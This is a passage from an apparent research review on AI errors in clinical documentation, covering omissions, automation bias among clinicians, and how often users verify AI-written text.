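Draper and colleagues found the same pattern in seven commercial scribes. Omissions were 83.8% of all errors. Doctors rated only 5.3% of them highly severe, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations, yet omissions accounted for 60% of the highly severe errors.

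Omissions were even more dominant in a test of AI medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases built from questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. The AI systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

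The NOHARM figure is consistent with the CREOLA result that hallucinations are more often major than omissions. In CREOLA, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major, whereas the NOHARM figure is the share of serious errors that are omissions. The same share in CREOLA is 77%, close to the NOHARM figure.

The tasks are too different for that closeness to mean much. A note-writing model can leave out only what was in the consultation, much of which is minor, while a model that gives advice has to generate each necessary action itself. Wu and colleagues define an error of omission as a failure to recommend an action that the experts considered appropriate. They calculated that a system that recommended nothing, and so made only errors of omission, would risk severe harm in 37% of cases.

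The scoring also raised the count of omissions, because Wu and colleagues' strict automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which physicians may not expect such an answer to cover in full.

A physician who knows the disease can notice a missing recommendation, such as a test that the AI left out. In a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, Wu and colleagues found that the physicians' plans would have outscored the AI assistant's advice if the physicians had added all its suggestions to their own, so they must have supplied some appropriate actions that the assistant left out. A missing fact about the patient, such as a penicillin allergy, is different because a physician cannot infer it from medical knowledge alone.

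Physicians' own knowledge helps them less in noticing an omission when they are asking because they don't know the answer. Wu and colleagues warn that an incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive", which is most likely to be true for a generalist asking a specialist's question.

### Drugs listed without the reasons for them

Users can sometimes detect an omission from the text that remains. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues analysed 64 public Reddit discussions, mostly among healthcare workers, in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026). In one, a clinician in inpatient rehabilitation described receiving an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. It was well written and listed the drugs the patient had started, but it didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant. The clinician couldn't tell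 whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose.

Here the unusual prescription prompted the question. The pneumonia summary has no such clue, because doxycycline is a common treatment. If the ward had chosen a rarely used antibiotic, the family doctor might have wondered why the man didn't get a penicillin. Even then, the doctor would only know that a reason was missing and would have to ask the hospital for it.

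The summary the rehabilitation clinician described listed every drug but did not connect the drugs to the patient's condition, so checking it against a list of drugs and doses would not have revealed the problem. Another contributor, who had used AI to draft discharge summaries, said the models tended to strip out detail. The contributor had to restore it but still found that the tool saved time.

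Atiku and colleagues use the term "oversight asymmetry" for situations where someone is expected to verify and correct AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it well. For example, a rehabilitation clinician had to continue a treatment without access to the reasoning behind it.

The evidence on missing reasons is thin because it comes mainly from one person's post and the replies to it, and the researchers did not verify anyone's profession. Omissions that nobody noticed would not appear in such discussions. The account shows that an experienced reader can notice a missing reason, but not how often readers do.

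### Detection software has the same weakness

Automatic checkers are also better at judging what is in a text than what is missing from it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight ways of using a language model to check clinical notes against transcripts. Each test pair consisted of a sound note and a copy with one error. The model gave the flawed copy a lower score at a rate of 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission (chance is 0.5).

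The researchers' explanation, which resembles Biro's, is that a model asked whether anything is missing has no particular statement to check. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Two versions of this method still missed most of the notes with omissions. One detected 24.6% of them and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes, while the other detected 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound notes.

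Both versions failed when the missing fact was still stated elsewhere in the note. This is a practical problem because 32% of the facts in the sound notes appeared in more than one place. An allergy might be missing from the allergy list but mentioned in the account of the hospital stay. A checker could reasonably conclude that the note contains the allergy, but a doctor who looks only at the list would miss it.

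The gap also appears outside medicine. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) planted errors in structured summaries of software faults. Their best model identified 95.4% of the additions but only 38.3% of the removals.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify text missing from a document. The models performed poorly, and did worse when there were fewer omissions. They improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap, much as an empty allergy field would help a doctor notice missing information. But whoever inserts the placeholder has to know where the gap is.

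*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) avoids this problem by specifying which fact to look for. The method changes that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and leaves the summary as it is. It then measures how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall more if the summary includes the original fact.

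In a test on 80 pairs of summaries, the method ranked a summary with an omission above a complete one 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best text-only method did so 64% of the time. But much of the signal came from the exact wording of the source. After the researchers adjusted for harmless rephrasing, the first method's rate fell to between 59% and 62%. The method also does not identify which facts are worth checking.

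### Who decides what mattered

Every summary has to leave things out, so counting an omission as an error requires a judgement that the missing item belonged in the summary. Clinicians often disagree about that. A wrong dose, by contrast, is an error even if the reader thinks the drug is unimportant.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, measured how often clinicians disagree about which omissions are meaningful. They trained a model on 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would cover in a summary. Their system then flags high-ranking sentences that an AI summary doesn't cover. *CARE* also judges importance and coverage separately, but uses language models for both. Two clinicians independently reviewed 250 flagged omissions from 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of them as meaningful, but both confirmed only 71.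 The average summary had 5.6 confirmed omissions if one clinician's opinion was enough, or 2.8 if both had to agree.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, found six omissions in 50 AI drafts at a hospital in Seoul. Six physicians had also written their own notes on the same patients, and in 21 of the 36 relevant notes, the physician had left out the same item as the AI. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items weren't critical to safety, but the comparison doesn't settle that question.

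Physicians also leave out important facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets and found that every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way. In the larger dataset, missing facts were the most common discrepancy. A system like OmitEHR, which learns what is important from clinicians' past summaries, could also learn to treat the facts they leave out as unimportant.

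Disagreement about importance also makes detectability harder to measure. A doctor who reads a summary and doesn't mention an omission may have missed it or may have thought the missing item unnecessary. A test that counts both as misses will make the omission look harder to notice than it is.

A written rubric can reduce the disagreement. When two models graded the importance of facts without one, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a rubric, two models reached 0.66, but the two tests used different models and facts.

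The objection is strongest against a single omission score for a whole summary and much weaker against a detectability score for a named item that bears on a known decision. Few doctors would argue that a summary for the next prescriber can leave out a new and severe penicillin allergy. A team can agree on a list of such items before rating, then score the detectability of each one separately. For any other omission, the worksheet can record how many raters thought the item belonged in the summary.

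## Automation bias and missed errors

A hospital doctor with the pneumonia patient's record open has everything needed to find the wrong dose and the missing allergy in the summary, but may still sign it uncorrected. One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system offers, or miss what it leaves out, despite available evidence to the contrary. The family doctor has no evidence against 5 mg of bisoprolol, so continuing that dose results from missing information rather than automation bias.

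The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA to study what people do when a cockpit computer is wrong.

### Two kinds of mistake in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka divides the mistakes into two types. A commission error is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary signs. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not announce it. A hospital doctor who leaves the wrong bisoprolol dose in the summary makes a commission error. One who overlooks the missing allergy makes something close to an omission error, because nothing in the draft prompted the doctor to think about allergies.

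In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

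Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 of the same six (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the evidence against each one was on the same screen.

The aid still helped overall. On the 88 events where it worked, students with it averaged 83.0 correct responses, against 71.9 for students without it. Their totals for all 100 events were 88.7 and 83.7, which leaves 5.6 and 11.8 for the 12 events where the aid failed. Students with the aid therefore gave about 0.13 more correct responses per event when it worked and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. If students went on behaving in the same way, the aid would stop improving their totals once it failed on about 20% of events. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which would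 be a poor assumption if some events, such as an engine fire, mattered more than others.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alert system falsely warned professional pilots of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, then stated in a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that when pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A doctor's sincere statement that they checked a dose is therefore weak evidence that they did.

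In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs and missed 31% of the unannounced events on average. The pairs did not do measurably better than the individuals, though they would have missed only about 10% if two students had watched independently and each had missed 31%. The co-pilot in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, but a colleague who countersigns a discharge summary usually has other work too. Mercolli and colleagues suggested a second signature as one reason to lower the detection score of a medical AI system. Skitka's result suggests that a team should first check whether the second person catches any errors.

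### Complacency, trust and sensible reliance

Complacency is checking a system less than the risk warrants. It can produce automation bias, but the two differ because someone can check, see contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. Of the three steps in catching an error, complacency makes looking less likely, while explaining away the evidence makes recognising the error or acting on it less likely. General inattention can't fully explain the missed events in Skitka's comparison, because students without the aid caught nearly all of them.

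Trust is a belief about how reliable a system is, and people can defer to a system even when that belief is fairly cautious. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students who used it estimated 82% on average. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −0.44), although one sentence in Skitka's report states this relationship backwards. Following wrong instructions correlated more strongly (0.66) with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

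It is reasonable to rely on a system without checking it when the check would take more effort than its likely benefit justifies. Someone who does this with a system that is usually right will sometimes accept an error, so one missed error doesn't prove bias. How strongly it suggests bias depends on how hard the check was. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge, so their deference is difficult to defend. It is easier to excuse a doctor who would have to search a long record for one routine detail.

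People can also rely on a system too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression.

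Wrong advice can also mislead people when they believe it came from a human. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This finding matters more for psychology than for a detectability score, because physicians can miss the error whichever source is named.

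### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To establish the system's credibility, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

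| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist had the image, which contained the evidence against each wrong suggestion. The errors were therefore detectable in principle, but even the very experienced readers gave a wrong rating more than half the time.

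The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice, because *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* gives the higher figure as accuracy with correct advice, not accuracy without AI. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 50% of the images correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. Some of the wrong ratings may also have been unrelated to the suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, addresses this by counting automation bias only when the resident's answer matches the AI's wrong one.

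The inexperienced radiologists may also have had good reason to defer to the AI. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, they gave the AI's accuracy a median of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten. The AI's suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 images, so copying every one would have scored 70%. Based on the figures in the table, the inexperienced group scored only about 62% on those images (0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8%). They had trouble distinguishing the good suggestions from the bad ones, and advising them to trust the AI less would not have solved that.

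In a smaller experiment, ten breast-screening readers in the British health service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that on the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers, whose eyes were tracked, fixated less often and for less time on these cases. Part of the drop in sensitivity therefore arose while readers were looking at the images, before they judged what they saw.

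Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries in brain scans. Among scans for which the AI gave false findings, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with the false findings marked. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3% in both conditions. Each of these figures is based on only 30 readings. Still, the contrast with Dratsch's experts suggests that a rate of automation bias measured on one task may not apply to another.

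### Wrong advice from a language model

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were given a category, whereas a language model gives an argument in fluent prose. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how doctors respond to such advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

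Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The score for participants' first-choice diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. According to the trial registration on MedPath, a clinically reasonable alternative diagnosis earned half marks, so this score is not the percentage of correct answers.

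The 14-point average loss probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on a physician who read it. Only half the cases contained one, so if the whole loss fell on those, it averaged 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, those who did lost an average of about 40 points on each of these cases.

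A team can't derive a detectability score from this trial, though. It scored physicians' reasoning rather than counting the planted errors they caught, and a physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis could still lose marks elsewhere. The comparison group had correct advice, so the gap again includes the loss of useful help. As Sánchez points out, the trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped a little or not at all. Physicians must have been able to notice some of the errors, because warning cues raised the average score by 7.6 points in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1.

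Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A doctor who edits an AI-drafted discharge summary normally sees the draft before forming their own view too.

Some evidence from ordinary practice points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the model's content. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often physicians catch errors, because nobody had planted any for them to find, and one copied wrong dose would hardly change a note's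 overall character.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement does not apply yet because, as Sánchez explains, an amendment of July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into regulated products, which include most AI medical devices. A tool that only drafts summaries may fall outside both groups.

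Making people aware of automation bias has had mixed results. Skitka gave some students training that explained both kinds of error and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference to either result. If the same holds for text, a warning about automation bias might help a doctor question a stated dose but do little to help them notice that a summary omits an allergy.

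Complying with an oversight rule does not show that a person is detecting errors. Sánchez notes that someone can satisfy a "human in the loop" requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. A hospital that treats the signature as an effective check in its risk analysis would then give the error too low a detection score.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People who search images for a target, such as a knife in X-rayed luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Vision researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to stop sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target.

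A simple model shows how much the demand for stronger evidence can matter. Suppose each statement in a summary gives the reader some level of suspicion. For true statements the level averages 0 and for wrong ones it averages 2, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reader queries every statement above a threshold, and sets that threshold to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed error and a needless query as equally bad. If p is the share of statements that are wrong, the best threshold is:

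t = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

When half the statements are wrong, the threshold t is 1 and the reader misses 16% of the errors. When 5% are wrong, t rises to about 2.47 and the reader misses 68%. The errors look as suspicious as before, but the reader is less willing to act on suspicion. If a missed error is 19 times as bad as a needless query, the best threshold at 5% is 1 again. A reader who gives the harm its proper weight can therefore avoid this part of the effect, although they may still stop reading too soon.

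Apart from any change in the kinds of error that remain, a more accurate AI could therefore leave errors that readers are more likely to miss. The more accurate tool may still be safer overall. If the share of wrong statements falls from 5% to 1%, while the share of those errors that readers miss rises from 40% to 70%, missed errors fall from 20 to 7 per 1,000 statements. With a fivefold drop in errors, the number missed would rise only if the share missed grew more than fivefold, for example from 10% to 60%. Because a detectability score can get worse while the tool gets safer, teams should always read the score alongside the error rate.

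The low-prevalence effect is still mostly an inference for AI text. The nearest result for written material comes from Bottoms and colleagues' work on distorted questions, which did not involve AI. In both language-model trials, the planted errors affected half the cases, far more than a useful tool would produce. Reading a summary also differs from searching luggage, because the reader doesn't know what the target looks like and may not think of the task as a search. An experiment could settle much of this by planting the same error in AI summaries for two groups of doctors, one whose summaries are otherwise correct and one whose summaries are often wrong.

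Sánchez notes that 12 of the 40 suggestions in Dratsch's test were wrong, a far higher share than in systems in clinical use, and warns against applying the results directly to practice. Radiologists in practice would meet wrong suggestions less often, but they may miss a larger share of them because they have less reason to stay alert. The proportion of cancers in reader studies raises the same problem. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, whereas standard reading in a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews found five cancers per 1,000 women.

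### Scoring with and without the bias

A detectability score will understate the risk if it assumes that readers are attentive. A team can either build automation bias into the score, so that it reflects what readers catch in ordinary work, or rate each error as if the reader were attentive and record separately how often readers are attentive.

The table compares the two for a hospital doctor with the patient's record open. The catch rates are invented, and the scores follow the ten-point intensive-care scale. The table assumes that doctors look properly in 30% of cases and always act on what they notice.

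| Error | Caught by an attentive doctor | Score | Caught in ordinary work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible discharge date | 95% | 1 | 29% | 8 |
| Doubled bisoprolol dose | 62% | 4 | 19% | 9 |
| Missing penicillin allergy | 45% | 6 | 14% | 9 |

Ratings that account for automation bias show the danger more accurately. A manager who saw only the 1 for the date error would not guess that it gets through 71% of the time. But accounting for the bias also changes scores of 1, 4 and 6 to 8, 9 and 9, which makes three very different errors look alike. On the radiotherapy scale, all three would get a 10.

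Keeping the bias separate preserves those differences, but a single figure for attention is unlikely to suit every error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that users defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to check. If so, doctors will look for the allergy less often than for the date, and the true gap between the two errors is wider than the table shows. Adding a fixed penalty of, say, three points to every score would be the worst solution, because it would ignore this variation and give errors that had scored 7, 8, 9 and 10 the same score of 10.

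The attentive catch rate can also change over time. Sánchez describes four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two three-month periods, so something else may have caused the fall. But if regular use of AI does weaken unaided skill, a hospital can't keep using the catch rates it measured before it bought the tool.

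A worksheet would be most useful with both scores. The score for ordinary work better shows which error needs attention first, and the attentive score helps in choosing a remedy. In the example, getting every doctor to look would raise the catch rate for the date from 29% to 95%. The rate for the allergy would reach only 45%, so the hospital would also need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the doctor noticing the gap.

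## How far users check what AI writes for them

The usual safeguard against errors in AI-written text is a person who reads it before relying on it. This works only if the reader checks the text carefully, has the source to compare it with, recognises the error and acts before it affects a decision.

### Review as the main safeguard in official guidance

Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device in Great Britain depends on whether a clinician reviews its output. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices there, covers these scribes in its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). A scribe that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes "for a clinician to review" is not a medical device, according to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies*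 (2026). A scribe that acts without such review, for example by placing orders, is a medical device and has to meet safety and performance requirements, according to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*.

BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that some doctors and patient advocates object that the ruling relies on clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The ruling also relaxes an earlier requirement that suppliers register a scribe as a Class I medical device to join the NHS's list of self-certified suppliers, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*.

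Guidance in other countries also relies on clinicians to review the AI's text. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents, 13 of them directly about AI scribes. The strongest point of agreement among those 13 was that the AI's text is a provisional draft until a clinician has reviewed it. An English hospital trust promises patients that clinicians will "always review the notes". An Australasian information sheet tells clinicians to confirm that the text is "true, accurate, and complete".

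The documents have much less on how to carry out the review, how much time to allow or what evidence should show it was done. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need an hour and a half to edit the drafts.

The errors to look for can also change. One test report in Atiku's collection found errors in summaries from every product tested, and accuracy varied as suppliers updated their software. A doctor who has learned which errors one version tends to make may be checking for the wrong ones a few months later. Atiku coded the documents alone. The search ended in May 2026, so the analysis does not cover the MHRA guidance.

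### How much clinicians say they check

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large teaching hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most of these regular users used ChatGPT, and their most common tasks were referral or discharge letters and discharge summaries. The 56 said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if left uncorrected in the record.

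People who trusted the tools more reported checking less (a correlation of −0.31). People who had come across an error reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who had not. Finding an error may make people check more, or checking more may lead them to find errors; the survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show which. People who seldom check will find few errors, and may trust the tool more as a result.

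The average also doesn't show which outputs went unchecked. Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that experienced users may focus their checks on the documents and passages that tend to go wrong, in which case checking 70% protects them better than it seems to. The survey can't show whether users skip checks for this reason or out of complacency.

The true figure may well be lower, because people were describing how well they carry out a professional duty. "Line by line" could also mean reading a draft carefully without comparing it with the record. Someone reading that way could catch the impossible discharge date in the pneumonia patient's summary, but not the wrong bisoprolol dose or the missing allergy, unless they remembered the case. Only about one in five of the staff surveyed knew of any guidance on generative AI from their own institution.

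A detectability score can change a lot depending on how often users check. In the earlier invented example, hospital doctors check properly in only 30% of cases, and the date, dose and allergy errors score 8, 9 and 9 on the intensive-care scale. If the doctors checked properly in 70% of cases, they would catch about 67%, 43% and 32% of these errors, respectively, and the scores would fall to 4, 6 and 7. A team that accepted the survey's figure without question could seriously underrate all three errors.

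### What an unedited note can show

Counting edits with software avoids relying on clinicians' own reports. In the California pilot of an AI scribe, Taylor and colleagues obtained edit counts from the scribe's supplier for 960 of the 7,545 notes. Physicians had left 143 of the 960 (14.9%) unedited, and the median note had 9.0% of its words changed. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

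Physicians may leave a note unedited because they read the draft and found nothing wrong. When physicians in the same pilot assessed a sample of drafts for errors, they gave 68% of them a perfect score. If the 960 notes were of similar quality, physicians edited at least 53% of them (68% minus the 14.9% left unedited) even though the drafts would have earned a perfect score. Many of the edits were therefore probably changes of style or layout.

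A user may also edit a note without checking its facts. The hospital doctor could rewrite three paragraphs of the pneumonia summary and leave the wrong bisoprolol dose in place. Correcting the dose would change only one word, or 0.2% of a 500-word summary. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes over time to spot changes in physicians' vigilance. The trend is more useful than a single figure, but the share would also rise if the drafts improved.

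The number of complaints is an even poorer guide. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, examined 50,123 visits in which 470 physicians at a large US hospital system used a scribe. Physicians left written feedback on only 467 visits (0.93%). One physician left 151 of these comments, and 415 physicians left none. When the hospital in Taylor and colleagues' pilot asked physicians to assess drafts, the physicians reported a problem in about a third. The products and hospitals were different, but the size of the gap suggests that physicians notice many errors they don't report. Dai and colleagues point out that a physician may correct the error and move on.

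### Links that few people open

People who use AI search summaries usually have no professional duty to check them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when the page had no summary.

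The sources were easy to reach, since 88% of the summaries cited at least three. In a February 2026 survey, 60% of US adults said they read such summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*.

The 1% figure doesn't measure how often people verify answers, because someone may check with a second search or by going straight to a website they trust, and someone who clicks may only want to read more. Many answers also don't matter enough to check. The summary alone can't explain the gap between 8% and 15%, because Google shows summaries more often for long searches and questions. The researchers also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may originally have seen a different page.

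In the data, people rarely open the links in AI output, though that is the most direct way to check it. A team rating an AI tool should lower a detectability score because of links only if it has evidence that readers open them.

### Drafts that no clinician has reviewed

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how many errors AI scribes leave for the reviewing clinician to catch. They ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model proposed possible errors, and a panel of models tried to refute those that seemed important. The panel upheld 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3%). A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of a sample of 21 findings, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample.

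No clinician had reviewed or signed the notes, so 31.3% is an error rate for raw drafts. In a sample of the notes, the share with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the panel's review standard was. Leaving out invented names, sexes and dates, some of which a patient record might have prevented, lowers the 31.3% rate to 24.8%.

Together, the audit and the Romanian survey give a rough idea of what review might achieve. If clinicians check a random 70% of drafts like these and correct every error in them, about 9% of all notes will still contain an error (0.3 × 31.3%). If they fully correct only half of the faulty drafts they check, the figure is about 20%. Clinicians who can tell which drafts are more likely to contain errors, and check those, would do better.

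Some of the errors could be hard for a reviewer to notice without access to the source. Two of the scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient. The doctor who made the call would know this was false, but a colleague reading the note a year later might have no reason to doubt it.

In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and the AI scribe listed an aspirin allergy. Replaying the recording would show that the entry was unsupported, but not whether the patient had the allergy. A false entry could stop the patient from getting aspirin for a heart attack. Some clinics won't have the recording. O'Kane and colleagues report that scribes differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate.

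A reviewer who checks AI output against its source can still fail to recognise an error. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, all of whom have ties to the company whose AI scribe they tested. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed the errors in about three-quarters of the faulty notes. But the clinicians may have applied a more lenient standard, and Fox and colleagues' own results show how much difference the standard can make.

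### Failures that users let pass

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied how often chatbot users show that something has gone wrong. They used AI models to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models identified a failure in 62,557 of them. These failures included factual errors and answers that missed what the user wanted. Of the failures, 79% were invisible, meaning that the user gave no sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible and 9% were mixed.

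"Invisible" here means that the user gave no overt sign of a problem, though they may still have noticed one. Someone who sees that an answer is wrong may close the window or fix the mistake without comment. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never responded to the answer. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

The labels are also uncertain. Three AI models first marked each conversation for signals such as user frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then chose the final label from a short report of those signals, without reading the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of failure labels when both used this kind of report, but on only 86% when both read the conversations. Two models are likely to agree more when they use the same short report, and their agreement doesn't show that the users would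 have called these conversations failures.

To see whether their results held for newer models, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had four later models answer them. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, a real improvement, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them, and the share of invisible failures doesn't show what people notice.

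Whether a failure becomes visible also depends on the user. In a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the same researchers had an AI model rate users' skill with AI in about 21,000 conversations. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled. The most skilled users had failures in more of their conversations (64% against 24%), but they attempted harder tasks and objected more often. Multiplying the two rates gives an invisible failure in about 14 of every 100 conversations for the most skilled users and about 21 of every 100 for the least skilled.

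The comparison is partly circular. The rating model counted critical questioning as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of low skill. A user who challenged a wrong answer was therefore more likely to get a high skill rating, and the challenge also made the failure visible.

### Human review of dictated notes

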